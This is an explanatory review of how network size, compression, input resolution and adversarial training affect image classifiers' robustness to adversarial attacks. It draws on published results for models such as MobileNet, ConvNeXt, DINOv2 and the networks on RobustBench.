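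Kurakin and colleagues also varied the width of Inception-v3 by multiplying the number of filters in every layer by a common factor. Under standard training, accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate width. If a lack of capacity were the main cause of vulnerability, the widest network should have done best.

Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the width of a small digit classifier, starting with two filters in the first layer and four in the second. For CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet with a version whose layers were ten times wider. With standard training, the wider networks were more accurate under one-step attacks, especially at small perturbation limits. The researchers don't claim a similar gain against PGD.

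Sun and colleagues likewise conclude that greater capacity helps against limited gradient-based attacks and reduces the transfer of adversarial examples, but doesn't bring real robustness. One possible reason is that larger networks produce larger logits, which weaken attacks that use the softmax probabilities. If so, FGSM's higher success rate on the smaller network would partly reflect how easily the attack finds adversarial examples, not how close they are to the original images.

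### Compression

Engineers also make networks lighter after training by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. With 8 bits per weight instead of 32, the full-width MobileNet v1 shrinks from about 17 megabytes to 4.3, but it still has 4.3 million parameters. Each weight changes only slightly at this precision, so the minimum adversarial distances should change little if the network stays about as accurate.

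The attack success rate may change more than the distances do. If the compressed network also rounds the values passed between layers, PGD has the same problem as it does against the rounding defence described earlier. A lower success rate against a quantised network may therefore only reflect gradient masking. Transferring adversarial examples from the original network to the quantised one is a simple check, since the two compute nearly the same function.

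Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, often followed by further training. It can raise or lower robustness, even in a linear model. Suppose the margin is 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c, where a, b and c are pixel values. The L1 norm of the gradient is 1, and pruning the smallest weight lowers it to 0.9.

| Image (a, b, c) | Distance before pruning | Distance after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
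| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Deleting the weight makes the first image easier to attack because the weight supplied a third of that image's margin. The second image becomes harder to attack, since the weight contributed little to its margin but gave the attacker another value to exploit. Whether pruning reduces robustness on average depends on the images and on which weights the engineer removes.

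In distillation, engineers train a small network to imitate a large one. Bubeck and Sellke showed that the law of robustness still applies to the small network. Starting from a larger network can lower the small network's bound only by a factor that depends on the logarithm of the large network's size. This result is a theoretical limit on what a distilled network can achieve and doesn't measure how one behaves.

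### A controlled test with MobileNet

MobileNet v1 suits a test of size well because its width and input resolution have separate settings. Its parameter count doesn't depend on the resolution, since the last pooling layer can average over a grid of any size. Su and colleagues changed both settings at once. A researcher could instead train every combination of four widths (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and four resolutions (128, 160, 192 and 224 pixels) with the same data and training procedure. Training each combination three times, to measure how much chance affects the outcome, would take 48 runs.

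The researcher would then run targeted and untargeted iterated attacks, tuned separately for each network, and measure the median ℓ∞ distance for each. Comparing networks with the same width but different resolutions would show the effect of input size. If the √d rule holds and margins don't change, the distance at 224 pixels should be about 57% of the distance at 128. The effect of width can be measured by holding resolution fixed, although the narrower networks will also be less accurate.

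To separate the effects of width and accuracy, a researcher needs wide networks that are no more accurate than the narrow ones. Stopping a wide network's training early would produce one, as would training it on fewer images. Results from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues and from Sun and colleagues show that both methods can themselves change robustness, so the test should include both. If the narrow network still has smaller distances than both versions of the wide one, accuracy is unlikely to be the cause.

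Further runs could test whether depthwise convolutions make MobileNet easier to fool by replacing each separable layer with a narrower ordinary convolution that has about the same number of parameters. For example, the separable layer with 256 channels described at the start has 67,840 parameters, and an ordinary 3×3 convolution with 87 channels has 68,121. If the distances rose while accuracy stayed similar, MobileNet's weakness would come from its design rather than its small number of parameters.

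## Whether size helps in larger models and under adversarial training

The evidence so far comes mostly from convolutional networks designed between 2014 and 2019, which have at most 144 million parameters and no defence against attacks. Some newer image models have 20 times as many parameters, and researchers have trained others to withstand attacks.

### Larger models and unusual images

Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Their training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Most of the models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others. The researchers measured success rates for six groups of alterations:

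- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent circles laid over the image
- semi-transparent patterns of nested polygons
- objects cut out of their photographs and pasted onto black or patterned backgrounds
- ImageNet-C, a set of 19 distortions such as noise, blur and simulated weather, each at five strengths
- ImageNet-R, the paintings and other renditions described earlier

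They averaged the success rates within each group, took the mean of the six averages, and fitted

success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters)

By this formula, a model with ten times as many parameters has a success rate 13.39 percentage points lower. ResNet50 has 25.6 million parameters, so its predicted rate is 141.18 − 13.39 × 7.41, or about 42%. DINOv2-G, the largest of a family of vision transformers that learned from unlabelled images, has 1.14 billion parameters. Its predicted rate is about 20%, but its measured rate was 10.3%, the lowest of all 36. The formula predicts that rate for a model with about 6 billion parameters, over five times as many as DINOv2-G.

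The formula is unreliable for smaller networks, because the smallest model in the study has 20 million parameters. Extending the line to MobileNet v2 gives an attack success rate of 54%, but no measurement supports that figure. The line also reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, which is not a realistic prediction.

Larger models also tend to have larger training sets. The correlation between the two was 0.59, so Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a second formula with both:

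success rate (%) = 137.67 − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters) − 0.46 × log₁₀(training images)

When the researchers fitted the attack success rate to training data alone, ten times as many images lowered it by 3.16 points. Adding model size to the formula shrinks that effect to 0.46 points, so most of the apparent benefit of data came from the larger models. The effect of model size barely changes when both are included. The correlation of 0.59 between model size and training data is low enough for a fit to 36 models to separate their effects roughly, though the researchers give no margin of error for either effect.

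Neither formula accounts for differences in design, training method or data quality. Four versions of CLIP-ViT-L-14, a model that matches images with text, have the same architecture and 427.6 million parameters each, but the attack success rate ranged from 18.5% to 27.1% depending on the training images. Under the first formula, a difference that large would require more than four times as many parameters.

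The parameter counts are also hard to compare. In the study, CLIP-ViT-B-16 has 149.6 million parameters, while ViT-B-16, an ordinary classifier with an image network of about the same size, has 88.3 million. The higher count very probably includes CLIP's text encoder, which does not process images.

The DINOv2 family avoids most of these problems. All four sizes learned from the same 142 million images, and the larger ones did better. This is good evidence that size helps with these alterations, at least within one family.

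The average also depends on how strong the researchers made each alteration. With faint circles, the success rate was 15.0% on one CLIP-ViT-L-14 model and 23.2% on another. With the most opaque circles, the order reversed, with rates of 87.7% and 83.0% respectively.

### The same models under a white-box attack

Because none of these alterations used the model's gradients, Zimmerli and colleagues recommended testing whether their scaling trends hold for attacks that do. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) ran such a test on the DINOv2 family in *Robustness Tokens*, although they mainly aimed to evaluate a defence. They trained a linear classifier on top of each model and attacked ImageNet photographs with 30 steps of PGD. The success rates below are calculated from the two accuracies, and the parameter counts come from Zimmerli and colleagues.

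| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 22.8 | 80.0% | 0.0% | about 100% |
| DINOv2-B | 86.6 | 83.4% | 0.0% | about 100% |
| DINOv2-L | 306 | 85.5% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| DINOv2-G | 1,140 | 85.2% | 0.3% | 99.6% |

DINOv2-G has 50 times as many parameters as DINOv2-S, but the attack fooled it almost every time. The model that did best in one study, with an attack success rate of 10.3%, failed almost completely in the other.

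The researchers limited perturbations to 8/255 and also kept the peak signal-to-noise ratio at 40 decibels or more. The second limit restricts the root-mean-square change to 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels, so the changes were much fainter than the masks and distortions in the other study.

Rates this close to 100% could hide a small benefit of size, and another result hints at one. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked the models on segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. The attack lowered the smallest model's score from 41.0 to 2.8 and the largest model's from 46.6 to 4.7. Measuring minimum adversarial distances would show whether size helps.

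*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast between ordinary and optimised alterations in a single model, DINOv2-S. The model correctly classified 94.9% of the images in another photograph collection. Mirroring the images, compressing them as JPEGs or removing their colour left its accuracy above 94%, but PGD with a limit of 3/255 reduced it to zero. *Beyond Classification* (2025) likewise reports that DINOv2 withstands common distortions but collapses under plain PGD.

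The fitted formula therefore describes how well models recognise objects in unusual images. A training set of millions of varied photographs may include many paintings, blurred pictures and partly hidden objects, but it very probably doesn't include images altered using the model's own gradients.

The defence that Pulfer and colleagues proposed worked better on larger models. It adds ten learned vectors, which the defender keeps secret, to the sequence of patches that the transformer processes. With this defence, the success rate of PGD fell to about 59% for DINOv2-S and 26% for the larger DINOv2-G. The researchers computed the altered images on the model without the secret vectors, so the attack is closer to a transfer attack, although they call it white-box. An attacker who obtained the vectors might succeed much more often, so these rates don't establish that the larger defended models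 are harder to fool directly.

### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem, finding the allowed change δ that increases the loss on an image the most. The outer part is the defender's problem, choosing weights for which even that loss is small. In practice, training repeats these steps:

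1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack them with a few steps of PGD or a similar method, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images and adjust the weights to reduce it.
4. Go on to the next batch and attack again from the beginning, since the weights have changed.

Each step of the attack takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with a two-step attack takes about three times as much computation per image as standard training. The extra computation is one reason results for large networks on ImageNet came later than results for small images.

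The attack in the second step finds only an approximate maximum. If the attack is too weak, the network may learn to resist only that attack, as the Inception-v3 trained against a single-step attack may have done.

### Why the task needs more capacity

Adversarial training requires a network to give the right label everywhere within ε of each training image, rather than only at the image itself as in standard training. This can take a more complicated boundary between the classes.

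Suppose an input has only two values. Class A has examples at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and class B has one at (2, 1). A horizontal line at a height of 0.5 separates the classes. If the attacker may change each value by up to 0.6, every example becomes a square that extends 0.6 in each direction. The squares don't overlap, but no straight line can separate A's squares from B's, because A's lie on either side of B's and reach up to a height of 0.6, while B's reaches down to 0.4. A linear classifier can therefore fit the three examples but cannot resist the attack, whereas a classifier whose boundary bends around B's square can do both.

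In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested the role of network capacity using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, not ImageNet. Their smallest digit classifiers learned from unaltered images but gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. Wider versions learned to resist the attack. This is direct evidence that a network can be too small for adversarial training, at least when it has only a few filters per layer.

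After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet had 79.4% clean accuracy and 43.7% accuracy under PGD, while the version with layers ten times wider had 87.3% and 45.8%. The wider network's higher robust accuracy came entirely from its higher clean accuracy, since the attack's success rate was 47.5% on the wider network and 45.0% on the ordinary one.

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* found that wider networks are less stable under attack. To counter this, it recommends giving stability more weight in training as networks get wider. This weight, called λ, sets how much stability counts relative to correct labels on unaltered images, and a value that works for a narrow network may leave a wide one less robust than it could be.

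### Network size on ImageNet

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) compared adversarially trained networks in three size ranges. They attacked 5,000 validation images with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The highest robust accuracy rose from 50.16% among networks with under 30 million parameters to 52.42% among those with about 50 million and 56.28% among those with 80 million or more.

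Differences in training affect these figures. The best small network had 300 epochs of adversarial training (an epoch is one pass through the training images), the best large one 250, and the best medium one only 50. Singh and colleagues also report results for two designs, the vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt, that had 50 epochs at every size. ConvNeXt is a modernised ResNet, here with small convolutions as its first layers. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies.

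| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22.1 | 65.2% | 39.2% | 39.9% |
| ViT-M | 38.8 | 71.7% | 47.2% | 34.1% |
| ViT-B | 86.6 | 73.3% | 50.0% | 31.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 | 69.1% | 47.5% | 31.3% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50.3 | 74.1% | 52.4% | 29.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.8 | 75.3% | 54.4% | 27.8% |

Robust accuracy rises with size in both designs and the success rate falls, so clean accuracy explains only part of the improvement in robust accuracy. Sampling error on each success rate is about 1.5 points, which makes the differences between ConvNeXts of neighbouring sizes uncertain, but the trend across both designs is fairly convincing. This is some of the best evidence that a larger network can be harder to fool, because the design and training are nearly the same in each comparison.

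However, design and training can matter more than size. The best small network, a ConvNeXt-T with 28.6 million parameters, reached 50.2% robust accuracy, while RobArch-L, an improved ResNet with 104 million parameters, reached 48.9%. A ResNet50, with about as many parameters as the ConvNeXt-T, reached at most 35.5%. Changing only the training of a standard ConvNeXt-T raised its robust accuracy from 37.1% to 48.6%, a larger gain than tripling the size of either design gave in most of these comparisons.

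ConvNeXt also uses depthwise convolutions, so its results add to the evidence from Xception that this component of MobileNet doesn't by itself make a network easy to fool.

Size may not always improve robustness to kinds of attack that were not used in training. All these networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The best large ConvNeXt had robust accuracy 6.1 points higher than the best small one under ℓ∞ attacks, but only 0.4 points higher under ℓ2 attacks and 0.6 points lower under ℓ1 attacks. For the vision transformers with convolutional first layers, however, the larger network was more robust under all three norms.

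### Larger images

Singh and colleagues also took networks trained on 224×224 images and tested them on other sizes without further training. For a large ConvNeXt at a limit of 4/255, moving to 256×256 images raised robust accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3%, although larger images should have made the networks easier to fool under the √d rule described earlier.

Most of this gain came from better recognition. Clean accuracy also rose, from 75.9% to 76.9%, so the success rate fell only from 26.1% to 25.5%. At a limit of 8/255, moving from 224×224 to 320×320 images lowered robust accuracy from 30.4% to 27.9%, even though clean accuracy rose. The benefit of more detail apparently outweighs the attacker's advantage only when the attacker's changes to the image are small.

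### A large network that trailed a medium one

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, found a less consistent effect of size. They trained three versions of XCiT, a kind of vision transformer, against a one-step FGSM attack. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose from 41.78% for the small version (26 million parameters) to 45.24% for the medium one (46 million), then fell to 43.78% for the large one (104 million).

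They then looked at individual attacks. Under ten-step PGD, the large network did slightly better than the medium one, at 52.22% against 51.50%. Under the first attack in AutoAttack, which adjusts its own step size, the large network did worse, at 46.14% against 47.58%. The large network therefore dropped 6.1 points under the better attack, and the medium one dropped 3.9. One-step training had probably made the large network harder for simple attacks to optimise against without making it equally robust.

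When the researchers trained the large network against a two-step attack, its robust accuracy rose to 47.60%, higher than the medium network's. The comparison favoured the large network, because the medium one had been trained against only a one-step attack. The extra step probably gave a small advantage, since Singh and colleagues gained only 1.1 points by moving from one step to two on a ConvNeXt-T. If the medium XCiT gained as much, it would reach about 46.3%, which is below the large network's accuracy but within sampling error of it.

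Using the same training settings at every size can therefore understate how robust large networks can be. A researcher who stopped after the first run could have concluded that robustness peaks at 46 million parameters.

### Capacity or ease of training

Larger networks may also be more robust simply because they are easier to train, rather than because of their capacity. Debenedetti and colleagues found that heavy data augmentation, such as blending two photographs or erasing part of one, greatly harmed adversarial training. Using only light augmentation raised the small XCiT's robust accuracy from 29.36% to 38.78%. They suggest that adversarial training already requires a lot of capacity, and that the network wastes some of it on the heavily altered images.

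Singh and colleagues later got the opposite result by starting from the weights of a network with standard training. Heavy augmentation then raised a ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5%, whereas the same training failed when they started from random weights. The network had the same number of parameters both times, so it had enough capacity but could not reach good weights from a random start. On the smallest ViT, heavy augmentation made almost no difference at first, but another 250 epochs added 4.8 points.

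This weakens the case that small networks do badly because they can't represent a robust classifier. Some, such as the smallest digit classifiers, can't. But for networks with over 20 million parameters, training length and starting weights seem to account for much of the shortfall.

### Greater depth and the limits of scale

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained ResNets with up to 638 layers. Accuracy under standard ImageNet training improves little beyond ResNet152, but robustness under adversarial training kept improving substantially. The extra layers also added parameters, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of size. It suggests, though, that networks large enough for ordinary classification can be too small for adversarial training.

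Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) studied how far such gains could go on CIFAR-10. They trained wide ResNets on large sets of artificial images and measured robust accuracy with white-box attacks. According to Zimmerli and colleagues' summary, robustness rose with both model size and the amount of data, but levelled off near 90%. This was partly because some attacks changed images so much that people misclassified them too, so a network can't reasonably be expected to give them the original label.

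The best network in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking comes from that work. It has 94 layers, each 16 times the usual width, and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a limit of 8/255. Several networks with 28 layers and ten times the usual width reach about 60%. The networks also differ in training methods and data, so size alone can't be credited for the difference. CIFAR-10 images are also so small that the 90% ceiling may not apply to ImageNet.

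### The RobustBench ranking for ImageNet

The leaderboard ranks networks by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, also invites results from adaptive attacks, in case a defence works especially well against AutoAttack.

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, took nine networks from the ImageNet ranking at the time. They left out some entries, so the ranks have gaps. The perturbation limit is 4/255.

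| Rank | Network | Parameters (millions) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L | 196.5 | 59.56% |
| 2 | ConvNeXtV2 and Swin-L combined | 394.5 | 58.50% |
| 3 | ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 58.48% |
| 5 | Swin-B | 87.8 | 56.16% |
| 7 | ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 | 55.82% |
| 12 | ViT-S with convolutional first layers | 22.8 | 48.08% |
| 17 | WideResNet50-2 | 68.9 | 38.14% |
| 18 | ResNet50 | 25.6 | 34.96% |
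| 21 | ResNet18 | 11.7 | 25.32% |

The largest networks are at the top of the table and the smallest is at the bottom, but the order in between doesn't follow size. ViT-S has a third as many parameters as WideResNet50-2 but is ten points more robust. The top networks are also newer and had more elaborate training, so the ranking exaggerates the effect of size.

The three ResNets at the bottom of the table come from one research group and had the same kind of adversarial training. AutoAttack's success rate was 50.53% on ResNet18, 43.84% on ResNet50 and 42.87% on WideResNet50-2. ResNet50 has roughly twice as many parameters as ResNet18, and its rate was 6.7 points lower. WideResNet50-2 has nearly three times as many as ResNet50, but its rate was only one point lower, which could be chance. The drop was similarly small at the top of the table, where doubling the size of Swin lowered the rate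 from 27.14% to 25.98%.

### Black-box attacks on robust networks

Djilani and colleagues also ran 14 black-box attacks on these networks. For the three ResNets, the results depended on the type of attack:

| Attack | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | WideResNet50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack (queries only) | 20.58% | 16.05% | 15.09% |
| TREMBA (source models and queries) | 4.06% | 3.56% | 3.22% |
| I-FGSM with momentum (transfer) | 1.28% | 1.68% | 1.34% |
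| LGV (transfer) | 2.27% | 2.92% | 2.58% |

Square Attack, like AutoAttack, succeeded less often on the larger networks. But all ten attacks that relied on transfer alone succeeded least often on ResNet18, although it is the smallest of the three networks and the easiest to fool directly. The differences are a percentage point or less, so some may be due to chance. The source model for most of these attacks was a WideResNet50-2 with standard training, which is more similar to ResNet50 and WideResNet50-2 than to ResNet18.

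Among the four large Swin and ConvNeXt networks, size made no consistent difference to the success rate of any black-box attack. Square Attack succeeded on 8.6% to 8.9% of images for all four.

The network with the most parameters, the second-ranked entry, did surprisingly badly. It combines a robust network with a standard one to improve clean accuracy, but seven of the black-box attacks fooled it more often than they fooled the older ResNets with ordinary adversarial training. Adding a second large network made this system easier to attack by transfer. Djilani and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples computed on standard source models transfer to the standard half of the combination.

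### How small a robust network can be

Evidence about small networks designed for phones is scarce. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Djilani and colleagues include an adversarially trained MobileNet, and the smallest network they compare, ResNet18, has more than three times as many parameters as MobileNet v2.

The nearest substitute is XCiT-N12, a transformer with 3 million parameters that Debenedetti and colleagues used for preliminary tests on 100 ImageNet classes. They attacked it with the first part of AutoAttack. With the usual training settings for transformers, it had 48.46% clean accuracy and 30.48% robust accuracy. The small XCiT, with 26 million parameters, had 85.06% clean accuracy and 54.80% robust accuracy.

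The attack succeeded on the lighter network 37.1% of the time and on the larger one 35.6% of the time, a difference that sampling error could explain. The lighter network's robust accuracy was far lower almost entirely because it made many errors on unaltered images. The larger network's scores are also suspiciously high, since two other transformers of about the same size had robust accuracies of only 33% and 36% in the same comparison.

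Better training settings raised XCiT-N12's robust accuracy to 42.02% and its clean accuracy to 68.78%, making the network much more useful. However, the attack's success rate on images the network classified correctly was 38.9%, slightly higher than before.

These results suggest that adversarial training can considerably help a network with 3 million parameters, at least with 100 classes. They don't show how a MobileNet would do with all 1,000 classes.

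### A small robust network against a large standard one

Adversarial training has a far greater effect on attack success than any effect of size found so far. Djilani and colleagues compared two ResNet50s with the same number of parameters, one trained normally and one adversarially. At a limit of 4/255, LGV succeeded on 90.1% of images for the normally trained network and 2.9% for the adversarially trained one.

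A robust ResNet50 also withstands white-box attacks better than a model many times its size. Singh and colleagues list a ResNet50 trained for a limit of 8/255 that has 54.9% clean accuracy and 19.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which gives a success rate of 64.1%. Pulfer and colleagues used PGD at the same limit against DINOv2-G, which has about 45 times as many parameters, and the success rate was 99.6%. The comparison favours DINOv2-G, because AutoAttack is stronger than a single run of PGD and Pulfer and colleagues also restricted the average size of the change.

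The small network's robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. It mislabels 45.1% of them, about three times as many as DINOv2-G does. An engineer who expects no attacks would have little reason to choose it.

Zimmerli and colleagues tested a small, specially trained network and larger standard ones on the same image alteration. They continued training the small network, a ResNet50, on a mixture of ordinary photographs and ones overlaid with a faint polygon pattern, then tested it with a denser and much more opaque pattern. The photographs came from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The last column estimates the attack success rate from the drop in accuracy.

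| Model | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy without the pattern | Accuracy with the pattern | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard | 25.6 | 99.90% | 26.17% | 73.8% |
| ResNet50, trained with patterns | 25.6 | 99.85% | 87.16% | 12.7% |
| ViT-B-16 | 88.3 | 99.72% | 59.49% | 40.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 86.6 | 99.97% | 86.52% | 13.5% |

The specially trained ResNet50 did much better than ViT-B-16 and about as well as DINOv2-B, which has more than three times as many parameters. It also handled patterns with different shapes or a different rotation. But it did well mainly on colour schemes seen in training, and the researchers conclude that its robustness does not carry over to new ones.
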